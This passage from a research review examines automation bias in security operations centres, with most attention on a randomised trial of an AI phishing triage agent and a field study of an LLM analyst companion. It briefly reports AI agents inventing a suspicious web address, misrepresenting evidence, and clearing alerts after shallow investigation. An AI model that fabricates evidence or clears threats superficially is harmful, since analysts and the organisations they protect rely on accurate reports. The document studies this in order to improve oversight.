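Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a large SOC where about one alert in ten thousand was linked to a true attack. No laboratory experiment of ordinary length can reproduce this rate. At the 86% group's average of 21 seconds per alarm, a participant would need about 60 hours to review ten thousand alarms.

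An automated aid's mistakes can mislead people who are searching for rare targets. *The message matters* reports four experiments in which people searched mammograms for rare cancers with a computer aid. They were more likely to report a cancer that wasn't there when the aid wrongly flagged one, and more likely to miss a cancer when the aid showed no message or a message that the patient did not need to be recalled. The effect was larger when the aid gave a message on every mammogram than when it gave one on only some. A language model that writes a verdict on every alert is more like the aid that gave a message on every mammogram.

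How people use the aid also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports another set of cancer-search experiments, in which people missed 21% of cancers when they used the aid only to confirm their reading and 32% when they used it interactively. Using the aid only to confirm did not lead to more false alarms.

### How many alerts analysts face

No standard figure exists for how many alerts a SOC receives. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of using language models in SOCs, cites reports of a few hundred to well over ten thousand a day. It also cites a median of about 100 a day, with the largest organisations approaching 1,000. These sources probably count different things. Some may count every match with a detection rule, and others only the alerts left for people to review after filtering.

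*The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a measurement of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day at one real SOC, apparently the same one. If 0.01% were linked to true attacks, that is about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning the rule correctly matched legitimate activity. "False alarm" is therefore a loose term for many of these alerts.

Filtering leaves fewer alerts, but each one takes longer. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigations, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual work, at 10 to 20 minutes each. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, more than nine analysts could do in eight-hour shifts without a break.

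Figures for uninvestigated alerts are less reliable. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America about security operations in 2026. CIO Dive reports that organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Crogl, a company that sells AI agents, commissioned the survey, and respondents may not have had exact counts.

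SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper from a security training organisation, says that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up with alerts and that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. It attributes both figures to SANS's own 2025 survey, but the published report of that survey, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, contains neither, so both are best treated as unconfirmed.

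In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them "very frequently", defined as more than 80% of the time, rose from 13% to 20%. A security vendor sponsored this survey too, but the results at least come directly from the survey report.

### Why the same workload produces both errors

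An analyst who can properly investigate only a third of the queue must still deal with the rest. Ndichu and colleagues list some of the shortcuts that overloaded analysts take: they suppress whole classes of alerts, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Analysts disregard a tool's output when they suppress its alerts and accept it when they rely on its severity scores, but in both cases they avoid the work of looking at the evidence.

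Analysts are more likely to ignore alarms when they know that most are false and each takes a long time to check. The intrusion-alarm paper cites experiments in which people were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and acted on its alarms at roughly those rates. When alarms came with too little information to check them, people tended to act on all of them or none.

People are more likely to accept an automated aid's output uncritically when the aid has usually been right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that they are least likely to catch such an aid's errors when they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Many analysts work in these conditions.

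*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators with a heavy workload may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier judgments of it. The researchers did not test this, because their participants had only one task. If they are right, a busy analyst who had come to trust an AI tool could keep accepting its verdicts after it got worse, and one who had dismissed it could keep ignoring it after it improved.

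When a SOC adds a language model to its alert queue, its analysts could easily both doubt the original alerts, because nearly all are harmless, and trust the model's clearances for the same reason. If one alert in ten thousand is linked to a true attack, a model that cleared everything would be right 99.99% of the time. Analysts could see thousands of correct clearances without learning whether the model can recognise an attack. The SOC's records may not show whether an analyst ignored an alert or accepted a wrong clearance, because both end with a closed ticket.

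Suppressing alerts that analysts have been ignoring can lead a team to wrongly trust the absence of alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes triaging the alerts a rule has produced from narrowing the rule so that it no longer produces them. Narrowing is permanent unless someone reverses it, and the paper finds that such exclusions accumulate. Analysts who join the team later see no alerts for the excluded activity and may not know that the rule no longer covers it.

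Performance measures could make this worse. Crowley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years running, with 70% of respondents citing it. An analyst who accepts verdicts without checking them would do well on that measure. In the same survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", though the survey did not test how often analysts accept wrong output.

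### What the reviews say about workload and SOC automation

Reviews generally conclude that workload makes automation bias worse. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists overload from multiple tasks, complexity and fatigue as aggravating factors. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* cites research linking automation bias to higher cognitive load and to consistently more accurate models. Both papers mention these links only in passing, so they give little idea of how large the effect is.

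Individual experiments are less consistent. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, interrupting people or giving them more complex tasks made no difference to their omission and commission errors. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues followed wrong suggestions even though they had no second task to distract them. Reducing the number of alerts would give analysts time to check verdicts but would not guarantee that they do.

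The main review of the problem in SOCs is Tilbury and Flowerday's *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024). They selected 48 of the 599 articles they found in four databases. They concluded that SOCs use automation mostly to detect and respond to incidents, that AI is becoming more prominent, and that the literature still supports keeping people involved. They also warned that more automation increases the risk of automation bias.

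Their guidelines call for tools that disclose their overall reliability, give a confidence level for each recommendation and show the options they rejected. The guidelines also call for tools to explain why an alert is malicious and justify their recommendations. These last two requirements assume that explanations help analysts judge a verdict. If fluent explanations make analysts more likely to accept wrong verdicts, the two requirements could worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

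Little of the review appears to rest on experiments that measured whether analysts accepted wrong verdicts. It was a scoping review, which maps a body of literature, and the researchers grouped the articles' content into themes instead of pooling experimental results. They describe the field as dominated by technical approaches, and many of the articles propose tools and test them on security data. The review's account of automation bias draws on aviation research by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues. The guidelines it proposes are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them on analysts.

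Evidence is still scarce. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' 2026 survey of alert screening had evidence from real operations.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how people and machines should divide tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in intermediate arrangements. Reviewing a verdict that an AI has already reached is one such arrangement, though stated preferences don't show how analysts behave at work.

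## The randomised trial of an AI phishing triage agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product on 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, and measured how often they accepted the AI's wrong verdicts. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts were much more likely than those without the AI to miss malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared. They were only slightly more likely to mark harmless emails as malicious when the AI had wrongly flagged them, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

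### Three groups and a queue of 25 emails

Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving up a password or opening something harmful. A large company can receive thousands of these reports a week, mostly about harmless emails. Microsoft's agent reads each reported email, decides whether it is malicious and writes a short rationale. A "malicious" verdict is a flag, and a "not malicious" verdict is a clearance.

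Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| AI group | 56 | Flagged emails first | Verdict, rationale and stated accuracy |
| Queue-only group | 59 | Flagged emails first | Nothing |

Each analyst classified 25 emails, one at a time, and could not go back to change an answer. Every email came with a folder containing screenshots, the text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. The AI group saw the agent's verdict on the main screen but had to open a text file in the folder to read its rationale.

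The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes for analysts to catch. To create a wrong clearance, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached the rationale from a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono made sure that no detail in the new rationale obviously conflicted with the email. The method produced ten wrong clearances and five wrong flags.

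The agent's clearances can be quite generic, which probably helped. In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent found "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware" and judged the branding and unsubscribe options consistent with a professional newsletter. Most of that would also fit a competent imitation of a newsletter.

Every queue contained four correct flags, one wrong flag, 19 correct clearances and one wrong clearance. The agent therefore caught 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of its flags were correct, which is close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples. The AI group read that about 80% of flags and about 95% of clearances were correct, which was exactly true of their queue.

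Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Their pay, mostly between $35 and $85, depended on how they ranked on both points and speed. This gave them reasons to be both careful and quick, as analysts have at work.

### How analysts responded to right and wrong verdicts

The control group had no verdicts to accept, so its column shows how often those analysts independently gave the same answer as the agent.

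| Agent's verdict | Same answer without the AI | Accepted with the AI | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 82% | 88% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Wrong flag | 48% | 54% | 6 points | 0.568 |
| Correct clearance | 65% | 86% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Wrong clearance | 17% | 46% | 29 points | 0.001 |

Analysts with the AI missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared. The control group missed 17% of them, so 29 of the 46 percentage points are over-reliance in the strict sense.

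The clearances also helped by reducing false alarms. Analysts without the AI reported 35% of the harmless emails that the agent correctly cleared, compared with 14% for analysts with the AI.

Bono does not distinguish between analysts' ability to tell right clearances from wrong ones (d') and their general readiness to accept clearances (c), but the acceptance rates are enough to calculate both.

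| Clearances | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clearances accepted (H) | 65% | 86% |
| Wrong clearances accepted (F) | 17% | 46% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.28 | −0.49 |

The small fall in d' could easily be due to chance, since each analyst judged only one wrong clearance. The criterion shifted much more, by almost 0.8. Analysts leaned towards calling these emails malicious without the AI and harmless with it. The AI mainly made them readier to let an email through, and there is no sign that it helped them see which clearances were wrong.

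The design made it hard for the rationales to help with that. Reviewers can catch a wrong verdict if its rationale gets a checkable detail wrong, such as the sender's address, but Bono had avoided obvious conflicts between the rationales and the emails. The agent's real mistakes might come with more clues, but also with more convincing rationales, because the agent would have written each one about the email in question.

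The agent's real mistakes would probably also fall on harder emails than the planted errors did. The control group missed 17% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared and 18% of those it correctly flagged, so the planted errors were on malicious emails of ordinary difficulty. If the agent's real errors fell on emails that also fool people, unaided analysts would miss more of them, and the AI might account for a smaller share of the misses.

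### The claim that analysts did not rubber-stamp

According to the paper's abstract, analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". In the discussion section, Bono drops "malicious" and claims that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts. This broader claim doesn't fit the results for emails the agent had cleared, and Bono acknowledges a few lines later that analysts were less diligent about those.

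Evidence for even the narrower claim about flags is limited, because each analyst saw only one wrong flag, so the trial compares 56 judgments with 52. The 6-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +25 points. The AI may have had no effect on how often analysts upheld wrong flags, or it may have greatly increased it.

For the same reason, the trial does not firmly establish that wrong clearances mislead analysts more than wrong flags do. The effects differ by 23 points, or about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold. Still, experienced breast-screening readers showed a similar pattern, in that the AI misled them mostly through its misses.

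Bono's other evidence is that the AI group spent 53% more time on malicious emails, an average of 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9 for the control group. People who were rubber-stamping the AI's flags would presumably have spent less time on these emails. (The paper's table gives the times in seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, and the table's total for the queue is 50.5.)

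However, the AI group saw the flagged emails first, while the control group saw malicious emails at random points in the queue. People are usually slower at the start of an unfamiliar task, so some of the extra time may come from unfamiliarity rather than careful checking. The queue-only group saw the emails in the same order as the AI group, so its times would help to show whether this happened, but the paper does not report them.

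### What the rationale contributed

Unlike the control group, analysts in the AI group saw a verdict, could read a rationale and knew how accurate the agent was. They also worked through the emails in a different order. Any of these four differences could have made them accept more wrong clearances.

Even without a rationale, the stated accuracy gave reviewers a good reason to defer, because someone who knows that 95% of clearances are correct should want fairly strong evidence before rejecting one.

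The order could have mattered because 19 of the last 20 emails were harmless, and an analyst who has just read a dozen harmless emails in a row may look less closely at the next. The queue-only group could show how large this effect was, because its analysts had the same order without the verdicts. But Bono uses that group only to divide up the productivity gain and does not report how many wrongly cleared emails its analysts missed.

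Analysts had to open a separate file to read the AI's rationale, so it may have had little chance to influence them. The paper does not report how many opened the file. The trial is therefore good evidence that analysts over-rely on an AI's clearances presented in this form, but it can't show whether fluent writing contributed.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The paper's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. This figure assumes that analysts review only the flagged emails and the agent closes the rest, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. In the trial, the AI group reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards what would have happened if they had skipped the ones the agent marked benign.

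The paper's averages show roughly how the calculation works. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious, so an unaided analyst who reads everything spends most of the time on harmless ones and finds a malicious email about every 24 minutes. An analyst who reads only correct flags spends 2.8 minutes on each and confirms 88% of them, or about one every three minutes. These rounded averages give a ratio somewhat above the reported 6.5, but the gain clearly comes from skipping the harmless emails.

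Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the cleared emails and 17% to seeing the verdicts and rationales. The AI's opinions saved analysts little time when they still had to read every email. The AI group took 50.5 minutes to review the whole queue, compared with 56.9 for the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The measure also leaves out the malicious emails that the agent clears. The formula depends on how many flags are correct, how many of those the analyst confirms and how long that takes. An agent that flagged one malicious email in ten and cleared the rest could score as well as one that flagged them all.

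Microsoft's announcements present the rate as a total. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) announced the agent's general release and claimed that it identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, repeats the figure and compares the agent with "human analysts working alone". A 6.5-fold increase in the total was impossible in the trial, because analysts working alone caught about four-fifths of the malicious emails. Even a perfect agent could have found only about 1.25 times as many. Neither post mentions wrong clearances.

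The other headline figure, a 77% improvement in accuracy, is based on the assumption that the agent made no mistakes. It refers to the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of malicious emails that analysts catch) with precision (the share of their reports that are correct). Under that assumption, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. With 80% precision and recall for the agent, it rose to 0.77, a 48% improvement.

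All of that smaller improvement came from precision, which rose from 42% to 88%. Average recall was 79% in the control group and 70% with the agent. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that the agent lowered recall by 4 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and concludes that it raised productivity without reducing protection.

That conclusion is too strong. One of the paper's stated questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual review, and the estimated loss is larger than that. The p-value implies a confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8, so a serious loss remains possible.

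The adjustment for experience is also puzzling, because it shrank the loss in recall from nine points to four, although the imbalance in experience between the groups would explain about one point. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, and they made up 20% of the AI group and 31% of the control group.

### Closing clearances unread

The agent already works this way. According to Microsoft's documentation, it marks alerts it judges harmless as false positives and resolves them, while flagged incidents stay open for an analyst. It records an explanation for both, but nobody has to read the explanations for resolved alerts.

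Bono defends the policy by arguing that reviewing cleared emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection, because analysts who can see the clearance are likely to agree with it.

We can use the acceptance rates to check how much protection it adds. Suppose the agent catches 80% of malicious emails. Analysts who review everything with the AI confirm 88% of those and catch 54% of the malicious emails it wrongly cleared, so their recall is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54%, or about 81%. Unaided analysts catch 82%, though the paper's summary of recall gives 79% and the paper does not explain the difference. If nobody reviews the emails the agent clears, only the first term remains, and recall falls to about 70%.

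The table applies the same rates to 1,000 emails with the trial's mix of verdicts, so 200 are malicious. The hours are rough because the paper gives average times only for malicious and harmless emails, not for each kind of verdict.

| Policy | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails reported | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything without the AI | 164 | 285 | 38 hours |
| Review everything with the AI | 162 | 128 | 34 hours |
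| Review flags and close clearances unread | 141 | 22 | 9 hours |

Reviewing every email with the AI looks clearly better than working without it, because analysts catch about as many malicious emails and report fewer than half as many harmless ones. They miss about 12 more malicious emails because they over-rely on the AI's wrong clearances, but they make up for most of these by confirming more of its correct flags. That gain is uncertain, and if the 6-point advantage on correct flags was due to chance, recall with the AI would be about 76%.

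The case for closing clearances unread is less clear. Reading them takes about 25 more hours and catches about 22 more malicious emails, or one for every 70 minutes. If only 12% of emails were malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, each extra catch would take about two hours. A SOC that can't keep up with its queue could easily have a better use for that time.

Reading the clearances also produces about 106 more false reports, or five for every extra malicious email caught. On accuracy alone, reading them is worthwhile if missing a malicious email is more than about five times as bad as reporting a harmless one. The trial's scoring treated a miss as four times as bad, which slightly favours closing clearances unread, even before counting the time saved. By that standard, analysts who accepted fewer than half of the wrong clearances were, if anything, a little too suspicious of clearances in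 general.

Four to one seems low for a phishing email that could give an attacker an employee's password. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, gives detection nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. The paper's reasons are that a missed attack does more harm and that the two errors probably have different causes. An agent that wrongly flags something has usually been too cautious, while one that wrongly clears an attack has more likely investigated superficially or made something up.

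Bono's second argument, that analysts would agree with the clearances anyway, is weaker. Analysts still caught more than half of the wrongly cleared emails, and their tendency to agree is also a reason to hide the verdict from them. If they had the AI's help with the emails it flagged but reviewed the emails it cleared without seeing its verdict, the trial's rates imply recall of about 87%, higher than under any policy in the table. But they would go back to reporting about a third of harmless emails.

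### How a better agent changes the calculation

The choice of policy depends heavily on how many attacks the agent catches. At the acceptance rates seen in the trial, reviewing every email with the AI matches unaided recall once the agent catches about 83% of malicious emails. Closing the emails it clears without reading them matches unaided recall only if the agent catches about 93%, because nobody recovers the ones it misses.

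Some agents now exceed that level, at least in tests. Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services replayed patterns from real cloud incidents in controlled environments to produce 794 test cases. Their own agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. They estimate from operational data that experienced analysts detect 85–90% and reject 70–80%. The analysts did not work on the same cases, so the comparison is approximate.

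If a phishing agent caught 97% of malicious emails and analysts treated its verdicts as they did in the trial, reviewing only the emails it flagged would give recall of about 85%, better than that of unaided analysts. Reading every email it cleared would add less than 2 percentage points. Analysts would miss far more by rejecting correct flags, as they did with 12% of them in the trial. With an agent this good, persuading analysts to take its flags seriously would protect an organisation more than having them read the emails it cleared.

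High detection in one test does not guarantee high detection elsewhere, however. Tsegai and colleagues tested agent designs that used the same underlying model but missed between 3.1% and 70.2% of attack alerts. If analysts closed unread every alert the agent cleared, recall at the trial's confirmation rate would be about 85% with the best design and 26% with the worst.

None of the five common designs investigated more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, and four retrieved fewer records before closing one. The improved design can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has done a reasonably complete investigation. It averaged 4.8 searches and lookups before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. This kind of requirement is one of the few remaining safeguards if people don't read clearances.

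A second AI check may not replace the human one. When Tsegai and colleagues had an agent review and revise its own decisions, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The separate judge in their improved design did much better, overturning 31 proposed decisions and being right each time. But all 31 were unnecessary escalations, so the judge caught no attacks that the first agent had proposed to dismiss.

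Microsoft has since extended the phishing agent to some identity and cloud alerts, and its documentation lists this extension as a preview. The trial tested only emails, so it provides little evidence about whether to close these other alerts unread. An agent's accuracy can vary a lot between types of alert. The Amazon agent rejected 82.7% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files.

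If a SOC closes agent-cleared alerts without reading them, it also loses its main way of learning what the agent misses. According to Microsoft's product page, a hospital network saves nearly 200 hours a month because the agent handles thousands of false-positive phishing alerts. Unless someone checks a sample of those alerts, the only evidence that they were false positives is the agent's own verdict.

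Analysts' feedback won't fill the gap, because analysts mostly correct the verdicts they read. If they read only flags, their corrections will mainly teach the agent to raise fewer flags. *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR* (Graewer, 2026), a practitioner's post on a Microsoft forum, sensibly recommends starting with a limited set of alerts and reviewing the agent's decisions every month. The post includes the false-positive rate in that review but does not mention missed attacks.

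A quick way to look for missed attacks is to give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the agent's verdict. In the 1,000-email example, the agent clears 800 emails, 40 of them wrongly. Reviewing 80 of the cleared emails would take about three hours, and the sample would contain about four wrong clearances, of which analysts would probably catch three. One sample is too small to measure the miss rate precisely, but several months of samples would show whether the agent is missing 3% of malicious emails or 20%.

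## How working analysts use AI-written reports

Bono's phishing trial could measure over-reliance because Bono knew the right answer for every email and had a control group. Researchers who watch analysts at work see more realistic behaviour, but they usually don't know the right answers. Banstola and colleagues accepted that trade-off when they built an AI companion and studied how analysts in a university SOC used it.

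### Six analysts and 108 tickets

Two of the researchers worked in the SOC for about 14 months. During the last four, they offered the companion to colleagues whom the managers considered experienced and who had worked there for at least six months. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them accounted for 100 of those tickets. The companion mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that fits on a single machine and is much weaker than the best models available.

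For each ticket, the researchers compared the companion's draft with the report that the analyst filed. A program scored how much of the draft's wording survived, and the median score was 96.7%. This score is a poor measure of the analyst's judgment because it compares only the sets of words in the two texts. A report can still score close to 100% if the analyst deletes the draft's last paragraph or adds a "not" to a sentence. A report written from scratch scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and machine names.

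Two researchers also coded by hand what each analyst had kept, cut or changed. Analysts filed the draft's text unchanged on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own on 10, so 91% of closing reports contained some of the companion's text. Scores were at least 95% on 59 tickets, between 75% and 95% on 21, and below 75% on 28. The researchers describe the choice as close to binary, with analysts either taking a draft almost whole or discarding it, but the 21 tickets in the middle range make that description slightly too simple.

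Analysts rarely argued with the companion. On 91 tickets, they sent it no messages after the one that started the investigation. The researchers recorded only one instance of someone asking it to explain its method or source.

An analyst who pastes a whole draft may still have checked it carefully, since someone who finds nothing wrong has no reason to rewrite it. The median ticket took 11.5 minutes from loading to closing, but that includes the companion's working time and any interruptions, so it doesn't show how long analysts spent reading.

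### Which verdicts the analysts changed

Analysts' verdicts matched the companion's on 67% of tickets, and analysts kept its recommendation on 69%. Both rates differed greatly between clearances and everything else. The paper gives most of the figures in this table, and the rest are calculated from its totals.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Recommendation kept |
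|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 20 |

All 38 benign verdicts stood. Analysts changed 36 of the other 70, making 34 of them less serious and only two more serious.

Analysts never removed the recommendation from a benign finding, since those drafts recommended no action and there was nothing to remove. Excluding benign findings, analysts kept 36 of 70 recommendations, or 51%.

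On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the companion's stated uncertainty and closed the ticket as benign. This count includes only benign verdicts, so it leaves out any doubts that analysts deleted from reports they closed as malicious. Fifteen of the 26 tickets concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer on a private network from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students also set them up on their own devices. The companion's reports identified the connections as unusual without reaching a firm verdict, but the analysts knew that such connections were ordinary on a university network.

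Banstola and colleagues say that the companion lacked a "prior", or background knowledge of how common something is. Their explanation is convincing, and closing the tickets was probably right nearly every time. But the same reasoning would lead analysts to dismiss an attacker's tunnel just as readily. Deleting the doubt also makes the closing report look more certain than the investigation was, which could mislead a colleague who reads it after a breach.

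In all seven cases where the verdicts conflicted outright, the companion rated the alert malicious and the analyst rated it benign. The researchers consider one of these a clear mistake by the companion. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some data-stealing malware also uses such websites, so the alert linked to a known malware sample as background. The companion's report described the sample as if it were on the machine, even though the companion had found no matching activity there.

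The researchers consider the other six judgment calls. In four of them, the analysts closed the tickets as benign because a firewall had already blocked the traffic.

### Whether the analysts over-relied on the companion

The analysts accepted all 38 of the AI's clearances. They may have relied on the AI too much, or they may have correctly judged that all 38 alerts were harmless. We can't tell which, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets, which would help if those analysts did not see the AI's drafts.

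The analysts' own verdicts can't replace that check. The analysts closed 24 tickets as malicious, and the companion had labeled none of them benign. By their account it missed nothing, but the record would look the same if they had failed to notice its misses.

A rough calculation gives some reason for optimism. If the companion had wrongly cleared one in ten malicious tickets, there would have been about three wrong clearances among the 38. If analysts had a 46% chance of missing each one, the rate in Bono's trial, they would miss all three only about 10% of the time. Either wrong clearances were rarer than one in ten, or these analysts deferred more than Bono's did. The calculation can't rule out one or two misses.

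Analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion. They may have picked alerts that already looked harmless, so a benign verdict only confirmed what they thought. They may also have kept the strangest alerts for themselves, so these 108 tickets may not show how they would treat an AI verdict on every alert.

Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations seem to ease the concern about overtrust, and they have some good evidence. On one ticket, the companion made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. Nothing in the draft showed that the address was invented, but the analyst asked where it came from. Analysts also filled in evidence that the companion had failed to find on 12 tickets, and added their own screenshots on 51. At least some of the time, they clearly did more than paste in reports unread.

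However, the analysts overruled only verdicts that expressed suspicion or doubt, so this is little evidence that they checked clearances carefully. If any of the 33 tickets they closed as benign against the companion's advice involved a real attack, they relied on the companion too little, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some of their monitors' flags.

The conditions probably encouraged caution, too. The analysts were experienced, the researchers had told them to treat the output as decision support, and they used an unofficial tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust could change if management formally approved the companion. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," even though management had not formally approved it.

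### Screenshots as evidence

The first version of the companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used the companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added a tool that opens the web page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the draft. In the last four weeks of the tracked period, analysts used the companion on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

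The researchers argue that a screenshot is easier to verify than a sentence. A language model can invent a result, and a reader can't tell without repeating the lookup. Separate software takes the screenshot directly from the source's page, and the model in this study could not produce images, so an analyst can see at a glance that a reputation service flagged an address. The researchers conclude that analysts' ability to confirm information without redoing the work had the biggest effect on adoption.

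Analysts valued the screenshots, keeping at least some of them on 90% of the later tickets. The median reuse score rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the 50.0% figure comes from three tickets, and the researchers treat the comparison as purely descriptive.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that screenshots were only part of the reason. The companion followed written instructions that set the steps of the investigation and the layout of the report, and analysts could replace these instructions with their own. The median reuse score was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where analysts had written their own instructions, but 69.8% on the 38 tickets that used the original ones, although at least 35 of those 38 had screenshots. Analysts may reuse more of a draft when it resembles what they would have written, without necessarily trusting its conclusions more. The analysts who wrote their own instructions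 may also have been the keenest users to begin with.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, based on six months inside a multinational company's SOC. Analysts more often used an AI tool for writing log searches after the researchers let them paste in logs and added examples from the analysts' own work. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent. Hahn and colleagues also focused on whether analysts adopted the tools, not on whether they caught errors.

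Screenshots should help analysts catch invented lookup results, but they are much less useful when the companion looks up the wrong thing. In the malware mistake, the companion looked up the sample on VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine and alarming, but it would have shown results for a file that nobody had found on the machine. Similarly, a screenshot of an empty log search would be genuine even if the companion had searched in the wrong place.

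A screenshot also can't show what the report leaves out. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, 18 Google security analysts compared human-written and AI-written summaries of real incidents, drawn from a set of 50. Banstola and colleagues cite its finding that summaries written by AI alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors.

Screenshots could also lead analysts to accept more drafts without checking them any better. Analysts in the university SOC always attached screenshots to their own reports, and the people who reviewed those reports expected them. Adding screenshots to a draft left analysts with less work to finish the report, even if no one used them to check the verdict.

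In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They report that participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The interviews they quote provide only thin support for this. In the clearest example, an analyst reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time almost 60% of the time. If analysts do behave this way, screenshots could make them more willing to accept a verdict without making them better at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

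The university study measured only what analysts accepted, so it can't show whether screenshots helped analysts check the drafts or just made the drafts easier to accept. A proper test would give analysts wrong drafts, some with screenshots and some without. Other experiments have tested cited sources in a similar way.

### What practitioners say about over-reliance

People who work in SOCs are worried about over-reliance. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers, heads of security and red teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because they thought it would lead to missed attacks.

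The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: over-reliance, hallucinations, bias, data leaks and models becoming outdated. They defined over-reliance as "excessive dependence" that may reduce necessary oversight, a description that participants would find hard to rate as harmless. The ratings are good evidence that practitioners take over-reliance seriously, but they don't show how often it happens.

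Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on human factors: inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, and feeling less accountable for a decision shared with a machine. One SOC manager said people could find that the AI works, skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the AI is making decisions without anyone noticing. This closely matches Parasuraman and Manzey's account of how complacency builds.

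Participants also named coherent but wrong explanations as a cause, yet they disagreed about whether explanations help. Many wanted the AI to give its reasoning and sources so they could verify its output. One analyst objected that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer warned that a language model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect". They may disagree because readers use explanations differently, since citations help someone who opens them but may falsely reassure someone who only sees that they are there.

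Most participants thought language models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. The university SOC gives some reason to doubt this would work. Its companion already leaned towards caution, and analysts downgraded its verdict on 34 of 108 tickets. If a model raised even more doubts, analysts could learn to delete them.

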